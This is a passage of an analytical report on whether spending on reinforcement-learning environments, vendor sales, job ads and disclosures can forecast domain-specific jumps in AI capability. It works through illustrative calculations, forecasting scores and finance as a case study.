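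Estimates conflict on when models reach his 24-hour threshold. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, also from 2026, he put the 80% horizon of the best public models at a bit over one hour. Reaching 24 hours from one hour takes 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months at four months per doubling, so models would pass the threshold somewhat before his original date of late 2028. Naam cites an extrapolation from general benchmark scores that already gave 26.7 hours in September 2026. In the same comparison, OpenAI's internal figure is about 12 minutes. If the extrapolation is right, models passed the threshold without becoming able to design good environments, which suggests that task length was the wrong test.

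In 2026, Greenblatt was unsure whether building environments belongs with the work that models do best. It is hard to check whether an environment is sound, but he didn't know how much harm many flawed ones would do. Laboratories may know more than they publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

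### A steady total can hide a jump

Even if Greenblatt is right about overall progress, individual domains can still jump. His argument is mainly about software engineering, which he considers the most important ability to track. His reply about delayed spending also assumes that companies move resources from one use to another. If they move resources between domains, one domain can rise above its trend while another falls below its own.

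Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on each of four domains, and each improves by 10 points a year. The developer then moves $50 million from mathematics to finance. The third column below shows the results if gains are proportional to spending, and the fourth shows them if gains grow with the square root of spending, so each extra dollar adds less improvement.

| Domain | New spending | Gain if proportional | Gain with diminishing returns |
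|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | $100 million | 10 points | 10 points |
| Medicine | $100 million | 10 points | 10 points |
| Finance | $150 million | 15 points | 12.2 points |
| Mathematics | $50 million | 5 points | 7.1 points |
| Average | $100 million | 10 points | 9.8 points |

If gains are proportional to investment, finance makes 18 months of progress in 12 and ends the year six months ahead of trend; if returns diminish, it ends 2.7 months ahead. The average hardly changes in either case, so someone tracking only total spending and a general index would see nothing unusual.

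Moving the same sum into a neglected domain has a much larger effect. If finance had received only $10 million, the extra $50 million would multiply its budget by six. Under the same square-root rule, capability in finance would improve 2.4 times as fast as before and end the year 17 months ahead of its own trend. Spending should therefore best predict capability jumps when a domain first receives substantial funding, provided that the model can already solve a few of the tasks.

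In January 2026, Barber and Denain heard of a shift similar to the one in the table, from mathematics towards office workflows. Mathematical capability still jumped afterwards, so reallocation can't have been the main influence there. The example also leaves out transfer. If training on finance helped the other three domains, finance's lead would be smaller.

### The treadmill

As a model improves, it starts to pass some of its training tasks too often to learn much from them, so part of any new spending only replaces those tasks.

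Jerry Wu, the chief executive of Halluminate, calls the resulting pressure the "Moore's law of environments". He told Shao that the company's finance environments have to roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to keep pushing the best models. More complexity can mean longer attempts, harder reasoning or more files. In one task from a Halluminate benchmark, for example, an agent received 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes and had to revise a contract as the terms of a deal changed.

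The yearly growth follows from the doubling time:

growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

Complexity that doubles every eight months grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year (2^1.5), and complexity that doubles every six months grows by a factor of 4 (2^2). If costs rise in step with complexity, replacing a set of environments that costs $10 million this year would cost $28 million to $40 million next year and $80 million to $160 million the year after. A developer that raised its budget for finance environments from $10 million to $30 million next year would therefore be buying about as much useful practice as before, even though the increase would look like a major new investment. Ability in finance would probably continue on its existing trend.

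Wing expected Anthropic's spending on environments to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Dividing this by the growth in complexity suggests that the amount of useful practice would end up anywhere from 25% lower to 80% higher. The calculation is rough because it combines an investor's forecast about coding and computer use with a seller's estimate about finance, but it shows how a large increase in spending might do little to speed progress. But if Anthropic had been spending $50 million a year, the $1 billion it discussed would have multiplied its budget by 20, at least five times the increase needed to keep up with growing complexity.

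Wu's estimate describes one company in one field, and he benefits if customers believe they must keep buying. Costs may also rise more slowly than complexity. A developer can reuse a copy of an accounting program and buy only harder tasks for it, and AI can do more of the programming. If better methods halved the cost of a given level of complexity every year, spending would need to grow only 1.4- to 2-fold. Greenblatt thinks such methods might improve environments more than extra money does. In that case, useful practice could increase sharply while spending barely grew.

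### Does spending follow ability?

Better models also lead to more spending, rather than the reverse, because developers then have to pay for harder environments. Spending and ability would therefore rise together even if the extra spending had never pushed progress above its trend.

Developers also tend to buy environments where training has already worked. Barber and Denain attribute the strong demand for coding environments partly to demonstrated gains from training on code. Such purchases come after an improvement, so they would make spending look like a good predictor only if the improvement continued.

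Halluminate, by contrast, tests models on financial tasks, finds where they fail and builds environments for those gaps, Shao says. Investment therefore goes to domains where scores are low and have more room to rise. Suppose general progress raises ability in every domain by one unit on the logistic scale that Epoch AI uses for its indexes, with a slope of one. A domain where models score 51%, the best average result on Halluminate's August benchmark, would rise to 74%, while one where they score 90% would rise to 96%. The weaker domain would gain almost four times as many points without any special investment, so a forecaster who compared point gains could wrongly credit the environments for the difference.

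Customer demand can increase spending on environments and also improve capabilities through other investments. A developer that expects banks to pay for a finance product will probably buy finance environments, but it will also assign researchers to the product, build software around the model and give the model more computing power. Kourabi and Patel attribute the major gains of late 2025 to growth in computing for reinforcement learning, which developers tend to expand together with environments. Neither input achieves much without the other, so it may be impossible to separate their contributions.

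Spending can help forecasters predict a jump in capability even if it doesn't cause the jump. A developer may notice in private tests that its next model has begun passing 2% or 3% of finance tasks, which is enough for training to work, and order many more such tasks. The order would then be public evidence of an ability that only the developer had seen. But a government that restricted such purchases would slow progress less than the correlation between spending and progress suggested, because the model was already improving.

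Dated purchases and results from several developers could help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Order of events | Similar developers that did not buy |
|---|---|---|
| Environments cause the jump | Purchase, then improvement | Stay near their earlier trend |
| Spending follows success | Improvement, then purchase | May have improved already |
| Developers target weak domains that general progress then lifts | Purchase, then improvement | Improve about as much |
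| Customer demand drives several investments at once | Purchases, computing and staff rise together | Improve if they made the other investments |

Exclusive contracts can help show whether environments cause capability jumps, because they keep a vendor's environments from rivals. If the buyer's models improve sharply in the domain those environments cover and similar developers' models do not, the environments are a likely cause. If all the models improve together, general progress is a more likely cause, though rivals might have built similar environments in private. An interruption in supply, such as a vendor's bankruptcy or data breach, would be even better evidence because it has little to do with how fast the customers' models were improving. If the environments mattered and customers couldn't quickly replace them, progress should slow in the domains the vendor served.

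WeirdML was the only measure in Epoch AI's comparison that showed no acceleration. In it, models write machine learning code with only five submissions and no outside tools. A program scores the results, so the work is easy to check, but Epoch AI notes that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. This is consistent with the idea that dedicated training matters and easy checking alone is not enough for a domain to improve faster. However, Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before the rise of reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

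## What can outsiders see of where the money goes?

Without developers' spending records, forecasters have to rely on information companies publish for other reasons, such as funding announcements and job ads for accountants. Some of it appears before training starts, and some only when the model is released.

### Funding rounds and product launches

A funding round shows where investors expect developers to spend, but developers may have started spending long before. When Halluminate announced its $30 million round on 1 October 2026, it was already profitable, and its chief executive based its revenue figure on one quarter's delivered and paid work. Developers must therefore have been buying finance environments since the summer at the latest.

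In medicine, by contrast, investors may have committed money before developers spent most of theirs. Vig Chandramouli of Oak HC/FT, the firm that led both Halluminate's round and Alterra Labs' round in November, told Shao that frontier laboratories had not yet done much work on copies of health records, insurer portals and billing systems. But Chandramouli profits if developers follow, and Alterra says it already works with several of them.

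A company's founding is an earlier signal, but it is often hard to interpret. Alterra began in 2025 as ChartR, which worked with healthcare providers to study how models behaved in clinics. Anyone sorting start-ups by domain that year would probably have classified it as hospital software.

Funding is also hard to divide between domains or between training and testing. Plato's $16 million covers five kinds of office work. In June 2026, Patronus AI raised $50 million to stress-test agents in simulated settings, according to Stanciuc. That is more than Deeptune or Bespoke Labs raised, but whether it counts as investment in training depends on whether customers use the simulations to train agents or only to test them.

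Vendors sometimes reveal their plans by launching a benchmark. In August 2026, two months before its funding round, Halluminate tested seven leading models on 88 due diligence tasks for company acquisitions. Halluminate builds environments around the failures it finds, so the benchmark was a fairly good guide to what it would sell next.

Such a launch shows what a vendor wants to sell, which may differ from what developers want to buy. In a 2026 conference talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker named Cai criticised suppliers that generate plausible tasks with a chatbot, keep the ones on which a model disagrees with hired experts, publish those as a difficult benchmark and then sell data for raising scores on it. Cai's complaint about the tasks applies less to Halluminate, which based its tasks on real private-equity deals and had practising professionals write and review them, but the company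 still profits from low scores.

### Advertisements for experts

Experts have to write tasks and grading rules before a model can train on them, so recruitment should be one of the earliest public signs of where the money goes. Kourabi and Patel report that experts' contracts typically last at least a quarter. Around 3 December 2026, a platform called Terac was recruiting business professionals to evaluate slide decks for AI training at $110 an hour. The advertisement suggests that somebody wants a model to make better presentations, but it doesn't show who.

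CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that postings for AI training work typically don't name the developer and that workers must sign non-disclosure agreements. An undated Mercor advertisement, reposted by the job site drjobs.ae, seeks accountants and auditors to design questions about their occupation for "one of the worlds top AI companies". Another, for "Project Vesuvius", concerns research plans for open-ended machine learning problems. Its stated aim is to "evaluate and enhance" models, so the work could produce a test, training material or both.

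There seems to be no public count of these advertisements by profession. The closest thing is a job board, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, which listed 4,968 open roles from 60 platforms on 5 December 2026. It sorts them into 12 kinds of work, including one for agents and RL environments, but it puts law, medicine and finance in a single category.

The same site's pay survey, *The AI Training Rate Card*, does separate the professions, though it reports advertised pay and not the number of openings. These are its figures for the four weeks to 4 December:

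| Field | Platforms compared | Highest platform median, per hour | Lowest platform median, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | 18 | $110 | $30 |
| Finance and accounting | 17 | $180 | $18 |
| Medicine and nursing | 15 | $180 | $37 |
| Law | 11 | $141 | $20 |

The number of platforms hiring in a field is a crude measure of how widespread demand is. By that measure, finance is almost level with software, and law is well behind. But the count doesn't reflect how many people each platform is hiring, which may be one lawyer or a thousand.

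Advertised pay is a worse guide. Even among roles open to US residents, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, while Volga Partners advertised $24. If Surge posted more vacancies one month, average advertised pay would rise even if neither company changed its rates.

A count of open roles includes old listings. Some on AITraining.jobs are more than a year old, and only 369 of the 4,968 had appeared in the previous week. Tracking new listings is better, but it requires removing duplicates, because sites such as drjobs.ae repost the same Mercor vacancies.

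Growth in recruitment from one profession also has to be compared with growth in AI training work as a whole. *2025 IN REVIEW*, from the payroll company Deel, reports that general AI trainer roles filled across borders grew 283% in 2025, nearly quadrupling. If advertisements for lawyers had only tripled over the same period, law's share would have fallen. False alarms are also likely because AI companies recruit from so many fields. CBS News lists air traffic controllers and improv actors among the people they want, and Mercor's chief executive mentions wine hobbyists.

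### Developers' own vacancies

Developers also advertise for staff to build environments or manage vendors. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Anthropic was hiring for an Environment Scaling team, which builds environments and manages vendors, and for a Universes team, which builds highly realistic settings for long tasks. OpenAI wanted researchers for a Synthetic RL team, whose methods include simulators and self-play, in which a model practises against itself.

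None of these team names reveals a domain. Product vacancies are more specific. Anthropic and OpenAI were each looking for an engineer to build add-ons for financial services, and OpenAI had three openings for its health products. But an engineer who builds a product doesn't necessarily train the model behind it. The February advertisement for Anthropic's Cybersecurity RL team was unusually informative because it named both the domain and the method.

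The numbers of job listings are small. OpenAI's 21 vacancies in chip design made up 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 in total. Research accounted for 7%, or about 50. A new team for one domain might add three or four listings. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a listing may lead to ten hires or none, and that a cluster of vacancies can mean a large team is growing or that the team doesn't exist yet.

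Comparing companies by their job openings is risky too. xAI had 27 openings for people to produce or label data, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had none dedicated to labelling. Denain and Hutcheson take this as a sign that xAI keeps such work in-house and advertises it openly. The others also rely on human labelling, but they outsource it or hire less visibly.

### Partnerships with software companies

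A partnership shows that a developer wants its model to work with a particular kind of software. In early 2026, Barber and Denain pointed to OpenAI's recent health integrations. The three health job openings in March suggest that the company was still investing in health.

The announcement usually accompanies a product, so much of the training may already be finished. There may also have been no training. For example, Anthropic's Claude for Life Sciences connects the model to Benchling's laboratory software and to PubMed, a database of medical papers. Customers can use these tools through Claude, but the connection doesn't show whether Anthropic trained Claude on them first.

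A failed partnership can be just as informative. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that OpenAI was negotiating for access to Amazon's shopping platform while Amazon was blocking ChatGPT's agent. Amazon had also sued Perplexity, another AI company, over its shopping tool. A developer shut out of a real site has more reason to buy a copy of it from a vendor, and will not announce the purchase.

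### Public collections and bounties

Prime Intellect's Environments Hub is the most open part of the market. Anyone can inspect its environments, and the company has offered bounties, or fixed rewards, for ones it wants built. According to Barber and Denain, the bounties covered well-known benchmarks, textbook questions, connections to outside tools, and AI research tasks such as training a small language model as fast as possible.

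Popularity on the hub is weak evidence of what leading laboratories are buying. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Prime Intellect's Will Brown says the most popular environments tend to be the examples in the documentation. One is the word game Wordle, on which a very small model can visibly improve in about an hour. Another, WikiSearch, trains a model to search Wikipedia pages. Users adapt it by swapping in their own documents, so a download could be the start of a legal search tool or a medical one.

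Many users also keep their own environments private and use the hub mainly for comparison. The bounties for existing benchmarks come late by design, because someone has to identify a skill and publish a test of it before anyone can turn the test into a public environment. The hub does show fairly early which kinds of environment have become easy to build. Brown describes a member of Prime Intellect's residency programme turning existing hacking puzzles into environments, so much of the construction work in that field was already done.

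### Training reports

Technical reports on open-weight models (models anyone can download) are the only regular source of actual task counts. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Reflection have all published these counts, which avoid most of the uncertainty about purchases because they measure what a developer trained on.

A developer's report comes out too late to help forecasters anticipate that developer's own model, but it can help them anticipate models from other developers, who may copy a method that worked. Reports also define their categories differently, so a forecaster can't add up their counts, such as the nearly one million tasks in Reflection's report of November 2026. Developers of closed models rarely publish such counts.

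### What leaves no public trace

A developer can train heavily on a domain without producing any of these signals. The largest gap is in-house work, which laboratories have been expanding. OpenAI even has its own platform, called Feather, for outside experts, according to Kourabi and Patel.

Exclusive contracts make purchases more expensive and also hide them from outsiders. A vendor with one customer has no others to name, and a customer that paid for exclusivity has good reason not to disclose the deal.

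Even a complete list of sales wouldn't show how developers use the environments they buy, and vendors often don't know either. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier tend to use environments to collect good examples for models to imitate, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. The same purchase may therefore have different effects at two companies.

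Purchase dates can also mislead when developers buy environments as tests. Suppose a developer buys 500 insurance tasks in March to test its models and starts training on them in December. Purchase records would show only the March investment, so the apparent lead time would be nine months too long. If the developer used the tasks only for testing, the purchase would wrongly suggest that a capability jump was coming.

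Tasks made by AI, such as the coding tasks that SWE-smith produces, may never appear as purchases. Kourabi and Patel report that some companies are also trying to have models write grading rubrics, though in January 2026 the laboratories still relied mostly on people. If models start to do this well in law or medicine, that field could gain thousands of tasks while companies advertise for fewer lawyers and doctors.

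Companies with popular products can also train on what their users do. The coding company Cursor trained its Composer model at large scale using its own product as the environment, according to Prime Intellect's Johannes Hagemann in the Sequoia Capital interview. Kourabi and Patel say user data allowed Cursor and its rival Windsurf to build competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. For these companies, the number of users is a better sign of investment than any purchase.

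### Why dollar totals mislead

Market totals combine very different inputs. Slator's *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market* puts spending on data for AI at about $9.3 billion in 2026. That total includes datasets, services and software platforms, but only what companies buy from outside suppliers. If a laboratory replaced a vendor with its own staff, the total would fall even if the laboratory trained on just as many tasks.

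Some estimates also come from interested parties. The venture firm Wing, which estimated Anthropic's spending on environments, has invested in Bespoke Labs, according to Dina.

The largest sums mostly pay for people's time, including the hours experts spend grading models' answers. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake's gross annualised revenue from AI training has risen to nearly $1 billion. 300 simple website copies cost about $6 million, or 0.6% as much.

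But the website copies may provide far more practice per dollar. Suppose a developer buys those 300 copies, plus 6,000 simple tasks at $200 each, for $7.2 million in total. One pass through the tasks, with 64 rollouts per task, produces 384,000 automatically graded attempts. The developer can run the tasks again with its next model and pay only for computing. Kourabi and Patel add that laboratories save the records of old attempts and feed them back into earlier stages of training, so a purchase can still improve models the following year.

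At the $180 an hour that Handshake advertises for medical work, the same $7.2 million pays for 40,000 hours, not counting Handshake's fee. If doctors grade one answer an hour, the developer gets 40,000 grades, about a tenth as many, and each grade applies to only one answer from one model.

If the doctors instead wrote reusable tasks, at ten hours each, they would produce 4,000 medical cases with scoring rules, in a field where such tasks are scarce. Those cases could improve a model's medical ability more than 6,000 variations on a food-ordering task would. A forecaster needs to know how many reusable tasks the money bought and how many the developer already had.

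### What the disclosure rules require

None of the main disclosure rules requires developers to publish their training tasks by domain. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Providers must give the main types of source, such as public datasets, scraped websites, user data and text generated by other models, but they can describe private data from vendors in general terms.

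The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with the Act, goes into more detail. Companies that sign its transparency chapter document how they obtained their data, how many data points it contains, and its scope and main characteristics. Regulators can request this documentation but must protect trade secrets in it, so the public doesn't see it. The code doesn't require a separate count of reinforcement learning tasks.

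Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, and when the developer first used it. A forecaster would need the dates of first use for each domain, which the law doesn't require.

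These rules also fit environments poorly, because legislators wrote them with datasets in mind. In an environment, the model learns mostly from text it produces during its own attempts at tasks. A developer might list an accountant's 500 tasks as a dataset and leave out the copied accounting program where the model does them.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. It does not cover how developers spend their money. Outsiders may learn from the published documents that a model has become better at hacking, but only after the training that improved it.

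In the newest voluntary commitments, six American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, so it isn't yet clear whether auditors will look at training tasks.

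### Who already has the records

Developers have the complete record, since they know which tasks entered each training run and how much computing power they used on them. Vendors know what they sold in each domain and when. Recruiters such as Mercor and Handshake know how many hours people in each profession worked, which the public does not. An auditor could see as much as the developer if the auditor's contract allowed it.

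Developers could disclose how many tasks they have in each of ten or so broad domains without exposing the tasks themselves, the graders or the training methods, which are probably their most valuable secrets. The counts would still reveal a developer's priorities. For example, a company that had quietly tripled its tasks in chip design would lose part of its head start.

Publishing only an industry total would reveal less to competitors, but it would still reveal something because there are so few developers. Suppose five developers report their finance tasks to a trusted body, which announces that the total has risen from 20,000 to 50,000. A developer with 5,000 tasks can work out that the other four have 45,000 in total. If only one of those four sells a finance product, the first developer can guess that it has most of those tasks.

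A delay would protect developers further but would shorten the warning. In the domains where a public sign of investment came before an improvement, it came two to ten months earlier. A six-month delay would have left a useful warning only in competition mathematics.

Confidential reports to a government institute would need no delay, and rivals would learn nothing from them unless they leaked. The theft of Mercor's records about Meta's training systems in March 2026 showed that this risk is real. The institute would need little more than a quarterly table listing the number of tasks in each domain and the computing used on them.

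Such a table would have to cover every task a developer trains on, whoever made it. If developers had to report only purchases, those that wanted secrecy could make more of their tasks in-house, and the reported figures would fall even as training in a domain grew.

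## How could the indicator be built and tested?

Forecasters could test the indicator with public signals alone, even if developers never disclose how many tasks they train on. They would first need to fix a list of domains, a definition of a capability jump, the signals that count and a time window. Every quarter they would publish a probability of a jump for each domain, and later count the hits and false alarms.

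### Setting the rules

The list has to include domains that attract little investment, or the test can't show how often AI ability jumps without much investment. A forecaster could start with the 11 domains in the GDPx benchmark, which include chip design, biology, finance and law. But Kan and colleagues chose domains where they expect AI to be most valuable, and they deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The forecaster could add those three for comparison.

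The count also depends on how domains are divided. Halluminate treats due diligence, the investigation of a company before someone buys it, as finance, while Harvey, a legal AI company, treats it as legal work and added it to its agent environments in July 2026, according to Pereyra (2026). Each task should belong to only one domain. If the list divided finance into banking, accounting, tax and trading, one jump from a new model could be counted four times.

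A jump could be defined as a lead of at least six months over the domain's own trend, with a 90% interval entirely above zero. By Epoch AI's estimate, Claude Mythos Preview's seven-month lead in cybersecurity qualifies. GPT-5.5's three-month lead doesn't, and neither does Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead in computer use, which was just under six months in the most favourable comparison. The six-month minimum helps exclude leads that arise by chance. Scoring fourteen domains four times a year gives 56 comparisons, and if 5% of them were clearly above zero by chance, there would be about three false jumps a year without the minimum.

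The forecaster could record a signal for a domain when two different kinds of evidence appear within a year, each showing a rise over the domain's earlier level. Evidence could include vendors' sales to developers, a growing number of published tasks, or a developer's statement or job posting that names both the domain and reinforcement learning. Funding rounds and product launches would not count on their own, because they can come long after training or without any. Requiring two kinds of evidence reduces false alarms but delays the warning. Whoever judges the signals should not know the latest test results, since a surprising score makes earlier hints look stronger.

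The time window could be 12 months, because in past cases where public signs of investment came before an improvement, the lead was two to ten months. With a five-year window, almost any signal would eventually look correct. The forecaster should also record the lead time of each hit.

### What is a signal worth?

Suppose, for illustration, that AI capability jumps in 10% of domains in a given year. A signal precedes 80% of the jumps but also appears in 30% of the domains without a jump. Out of 100 domains, 10 have a jump, 8 of them after a signal, and 27 of the other 90 have a signal but no jump.

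chance of a jump after a signal = 8 ÷ (8 + 27) = 23%

A signal more than doubles the probability of a jump, and the absence of a signal lowers it to 3%. But 27 of the 35 signals (77%) are false alarms.

Reducing false signals would improve the indicator more than catching the few jumps it misses. If a signal preceded every jump, the probability of a jump after a signal would rise only to 27%. If signals appeared in 10% of domains without a jump, instead of 30%, that probability would rise to 47%.

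A short record leaves these rates very uncertain. If five of six past jumps had a signal, the hit rate would be 83%, but its exact 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to nearly 100%. At the lower end, with the other illustrative figures unchanged, a signal would raise the probability of a jump from 10% to only 12%. Five out of six would still be good evidence of some connection, because signals scattered at random over 30% of domains would precede at least five of the six jumps only about 1% of the time. But this holds only if the forecaster didn't choose the six jumps because their funding was well known.

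The real record is even shorter. Under the six-month rule, 2026 had perhaps two jumps, one in cybersecurity and one in research mathematics, and the mathematics jump counts only if progress is measured by problems solved instead of test scores. Public signs of investment came before the cybersecurity jump but not the mathematics one. With one hit out of two, the 95% confidence interval for the share of jumps preceded by such signs runs from 1% to 99%.

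Narrowing the interval to about ten points on either side of 80% would require about 60 jumps, and 14 domains that each have a 10% chance of a jump per year would take more than 40 years to produce them. Forecasters can learn faster by predicting how many months each domain will be ahead of or behind its trend, because every domain then provides a result every year. They can also score each developer separately. Both methods add less evidence than they seem to, because one general advance can lift many domains and developers at once.

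### Keeping score

Simple accuracy is a poor way to judge the forecasts. Someone who never predicted a jump would be right in 90 of the 100 illustrative domains, while someone who predicted one after every signal would be right in only 71 but would have warned of eight jumps.

The Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if a jump occurs and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. A forecast that gives every domain a 10% chance of a jump scores 0.090. One that gives 23% to domains with a signal and 3% to the rest scores 0.081, about a tenth better. An indicator with an 80% hit rate would therefore improve forecasts, but by much less than one might expect from the hit rate.

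Quarterly forecasts that each cover the next 12 months overlap, so the same jump can fall within four of them. The forecaster should count that jump as one event.

In outside tests, a model's score can also jump without any change in ability if its developer loosens its safety filters. On GDPx, filters lower the scores of some models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads in biology, and Kan and colleagues think this is probably because its filters are weaker.

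Familiar test questions cause a similar problem. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* compares scores on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, with scores on a version that includes Mercor's new tasks. GPT-6 Sol falls from 89.4% to 63.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 86.6% to 73.0%. The new tasks may just be harder, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 also overtakes GPT-6 Sol, as one would expect if familiarity with the public test had raised GPT-6 Sol's score more. A forecaster should keep some tasks private and unsold.

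Publishing dated forecasts stops forecasters from quietly revising them, but it may also change how companies behave. A vendor could advertise a high probability to win customers, and a developer could word its job advertisements more vaguely. Sealing the forecasts for six months would reduce both effects, but the warning might then come too late. The forecaster could share the sealed version with a government institute in the meantime.

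### Rival methods

The simplest alternative, and the baseline any other indicator has to beat, is to extend the domain's own trend. In cybersecurity, this would have forecast Mythos Preview's level of skill about seven months later than it arrived, and GPT-5.5's about three months later. Forecasts of how long a software task AI can complete also proved too low in early 2026. By definition, extending a trend can't predict a departure from it. But most domains probably don't jump in most years, so the method will often be close. It also estimates when AI will reach a given level, which can't be estimated from spending.

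Another method is to give a model many attempts at hard tasks and count the rare successes. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 tasks that take junior investment bankers five hours on average. Each model had three attempts at every task, and a result counted as acceptable if its score roughly matched that of work bankers would send on after light edits. GPT-5.4 did best, with acceptable work in 16% of attempts, and it succeeded all three times on 13% of tasks. These figures imply that it succeeded at least once on about 18–22% of tasks. Most of the other models gained more from extra attempts.

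On the remaining tasks, roughly four-fifths of the total, three failures are weak evidence of whether success is impossible or only rare. If a task's true pass rate is 2%, all three attempts will fail 94% of the time. Detecting rare successes reliably would take something like the 64 or 128 attempts that developers use.

The method's predictive record is mixed at best. In the chess experiments, models that started out better gained more from reinforcement learning, which supports the method. But the model tested on Manufactoria puzzles later solved a family of them that it had always failed, which is evidence against it.

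The third method is to train a model briefly on tasks from the domain and see how fast it improves. Lau and colleagues used a variant of GRPO to train two Alibaba models on 80 of the banking tasks, then tested them on the other 20. They scored each model by the share of marking criteria it met, weighted by importance. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 1% to 13%, and the 32-billion-parameter model's rose from 3% to 12%. The trained models used their tools more often, and the researchers found no evidence of reward hacking.

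*Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result from the investment firm Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines. A custom model trained on expert-labelled examples beat frontier models at identifying relevant financial information, at much lower cost.

Both experiments show that models can learn financial work from modest amounts of expert material, but predicting a jump is harder. The small banking models may have improved mainly by learning to use tools at all. GPT-5.4 already met more than half of the criteria and no longer needed to learn this. To test the method's predictions, researchers would have to measure early learning in several domains and then follow commercial models for a year or more. They would also need separate practice tasks, because training on a benchmark spoils it as a test, and Lau and colleagues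 ask others not to train on theirs.

### Combining spending with a low pass rate

Investment and rare successes together should predict capability jumps better than either does alone. A model learns from a task only if some of its attempts succeed, so money spent on tasks it always fails may achieve nothing for a long time. A model that succeeds 3% of the time could improve quickly, but it may stay at 3% if nobody trains it on such tasks.

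The table below extends the illustrative example. It assumes that eight of the ten jumping domains have a low but non-zero pass rate on hard tasks, as do a third of the quiet domains with an investment signal and a third of those without one.

| Signal of investment | Low but non-zero pass rate | Domains | Jumps | Chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 16 | 7 | 44% |
| Yes | No | 19 | 1 | 5% |
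| No | Yes | 22 | 1 | 5% |
| No | No | 43 | 1 | 2% |

The signal alone indicates a 23% chance of a jump and the pass rate alone 21%, but together they indicate 44%. Requiring both misses one more jump, because only seven of the ten were preceded by both.

This advantage depends on the two signs being fairly independent in quiet domains. They may not be, because developers can test their models privately and buy tasks the models have just begun to solve. If all 27 quiet domains with a signal also had a low pass rate, the combined chance would fall to 7 in 34, or 21%, and measuring the pass rate would add nothing. Forecasters should record both signs separately for a few years before relying on them together.

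Measuring the pass rate is cheap. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test of 21 private-equity and investment-banking tasks that take a professional 27 hours on average. An attempt by GPT-6 Astra, the best model, costs $6.73, so 64 attempts at every task would cost about $9,000.

### Finance as a live case

Finance meets the investment condition better than most domains. These are the main public signs from 2026:

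| Date | Event | Counts under the rules above? |
|---|---|---|
| By April | Public evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic had optimised models for investment banking, among other work | Yes, as developers' training |
| 17 July | Harvey adds due diligence to its agent environments | No, if the list files it under law |
| 10 September | OpenAI launches a version of ChatGPT for financial firms | No, because a product may need no new training |
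| 1 October | Halluminate reports paid work for four of the top five American laboratories | Yes, as vendor sales |
| 27 October | Surge AI publishes 50 tax environments as a benchmark | No, because no developer is known to have bought them |

The April evidence comes from Lau and colleagues, who name GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as the first frontier models with public signs of such optimisation. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra for research, financial modelling and client documents (*Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services*). Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) contains 1,789 files of tax records. E.env, a start-up that builds trading environments from market data, is a much weaker sign. Its website, *Environments for intelligence that adapts*, invites visitors to join a waitlist, which shows that investors see a possible market but not that developers have bought anything.

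Halluminate's sales are the strongest evidence because they involve completed work. Shao reports, citing the company's chief executive, that individual researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also invested in its October funding round.

Halluminate's test from August suggests that models still had much to learn. Its 88 tasks take an agent through a complete due diligence process. Halluminate's *RL Environments for Financial Services* says that an attempt can take hundreds of steps in a simulated desktop, and that fixed checks and AI agents verify the results. The best of seven frontier models averaged 51%. Agents left out required changes, chose the wrong method of analysis or relied on information that a later document had replaced.

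Halluminate's 51% is an average, so the rate of complete success could be low, as it was in the banking test. There, GPT-5.4 met just over half of the weighted criteria, but only 2% of its results met every criterion that bankers considered critical, and bankers rated none of its work ready to send. A low rate for Halluminate would fit the learnability condition, but only a count of complete successes could confirm it.

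Other finance tests give very different results. On 19 November 2026, the best model on Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, which covers research by financial analysts, had a score of 69.5%, and 20 models were within seven points of one another.

| Test | Work | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor's APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting | 75.5% |
| Vals AI's Finance Agent | Analyst research | 69.5% |
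| Mercor's APEX-Accounting | Accounting | 61.8% |
| DeepFinance | Long banking and private-equity tasks | 57.6% |
| Halluminate | Due diligence | 51% |
| GDPx | Very hard finance tasks | 0% for nearly every model at launch |

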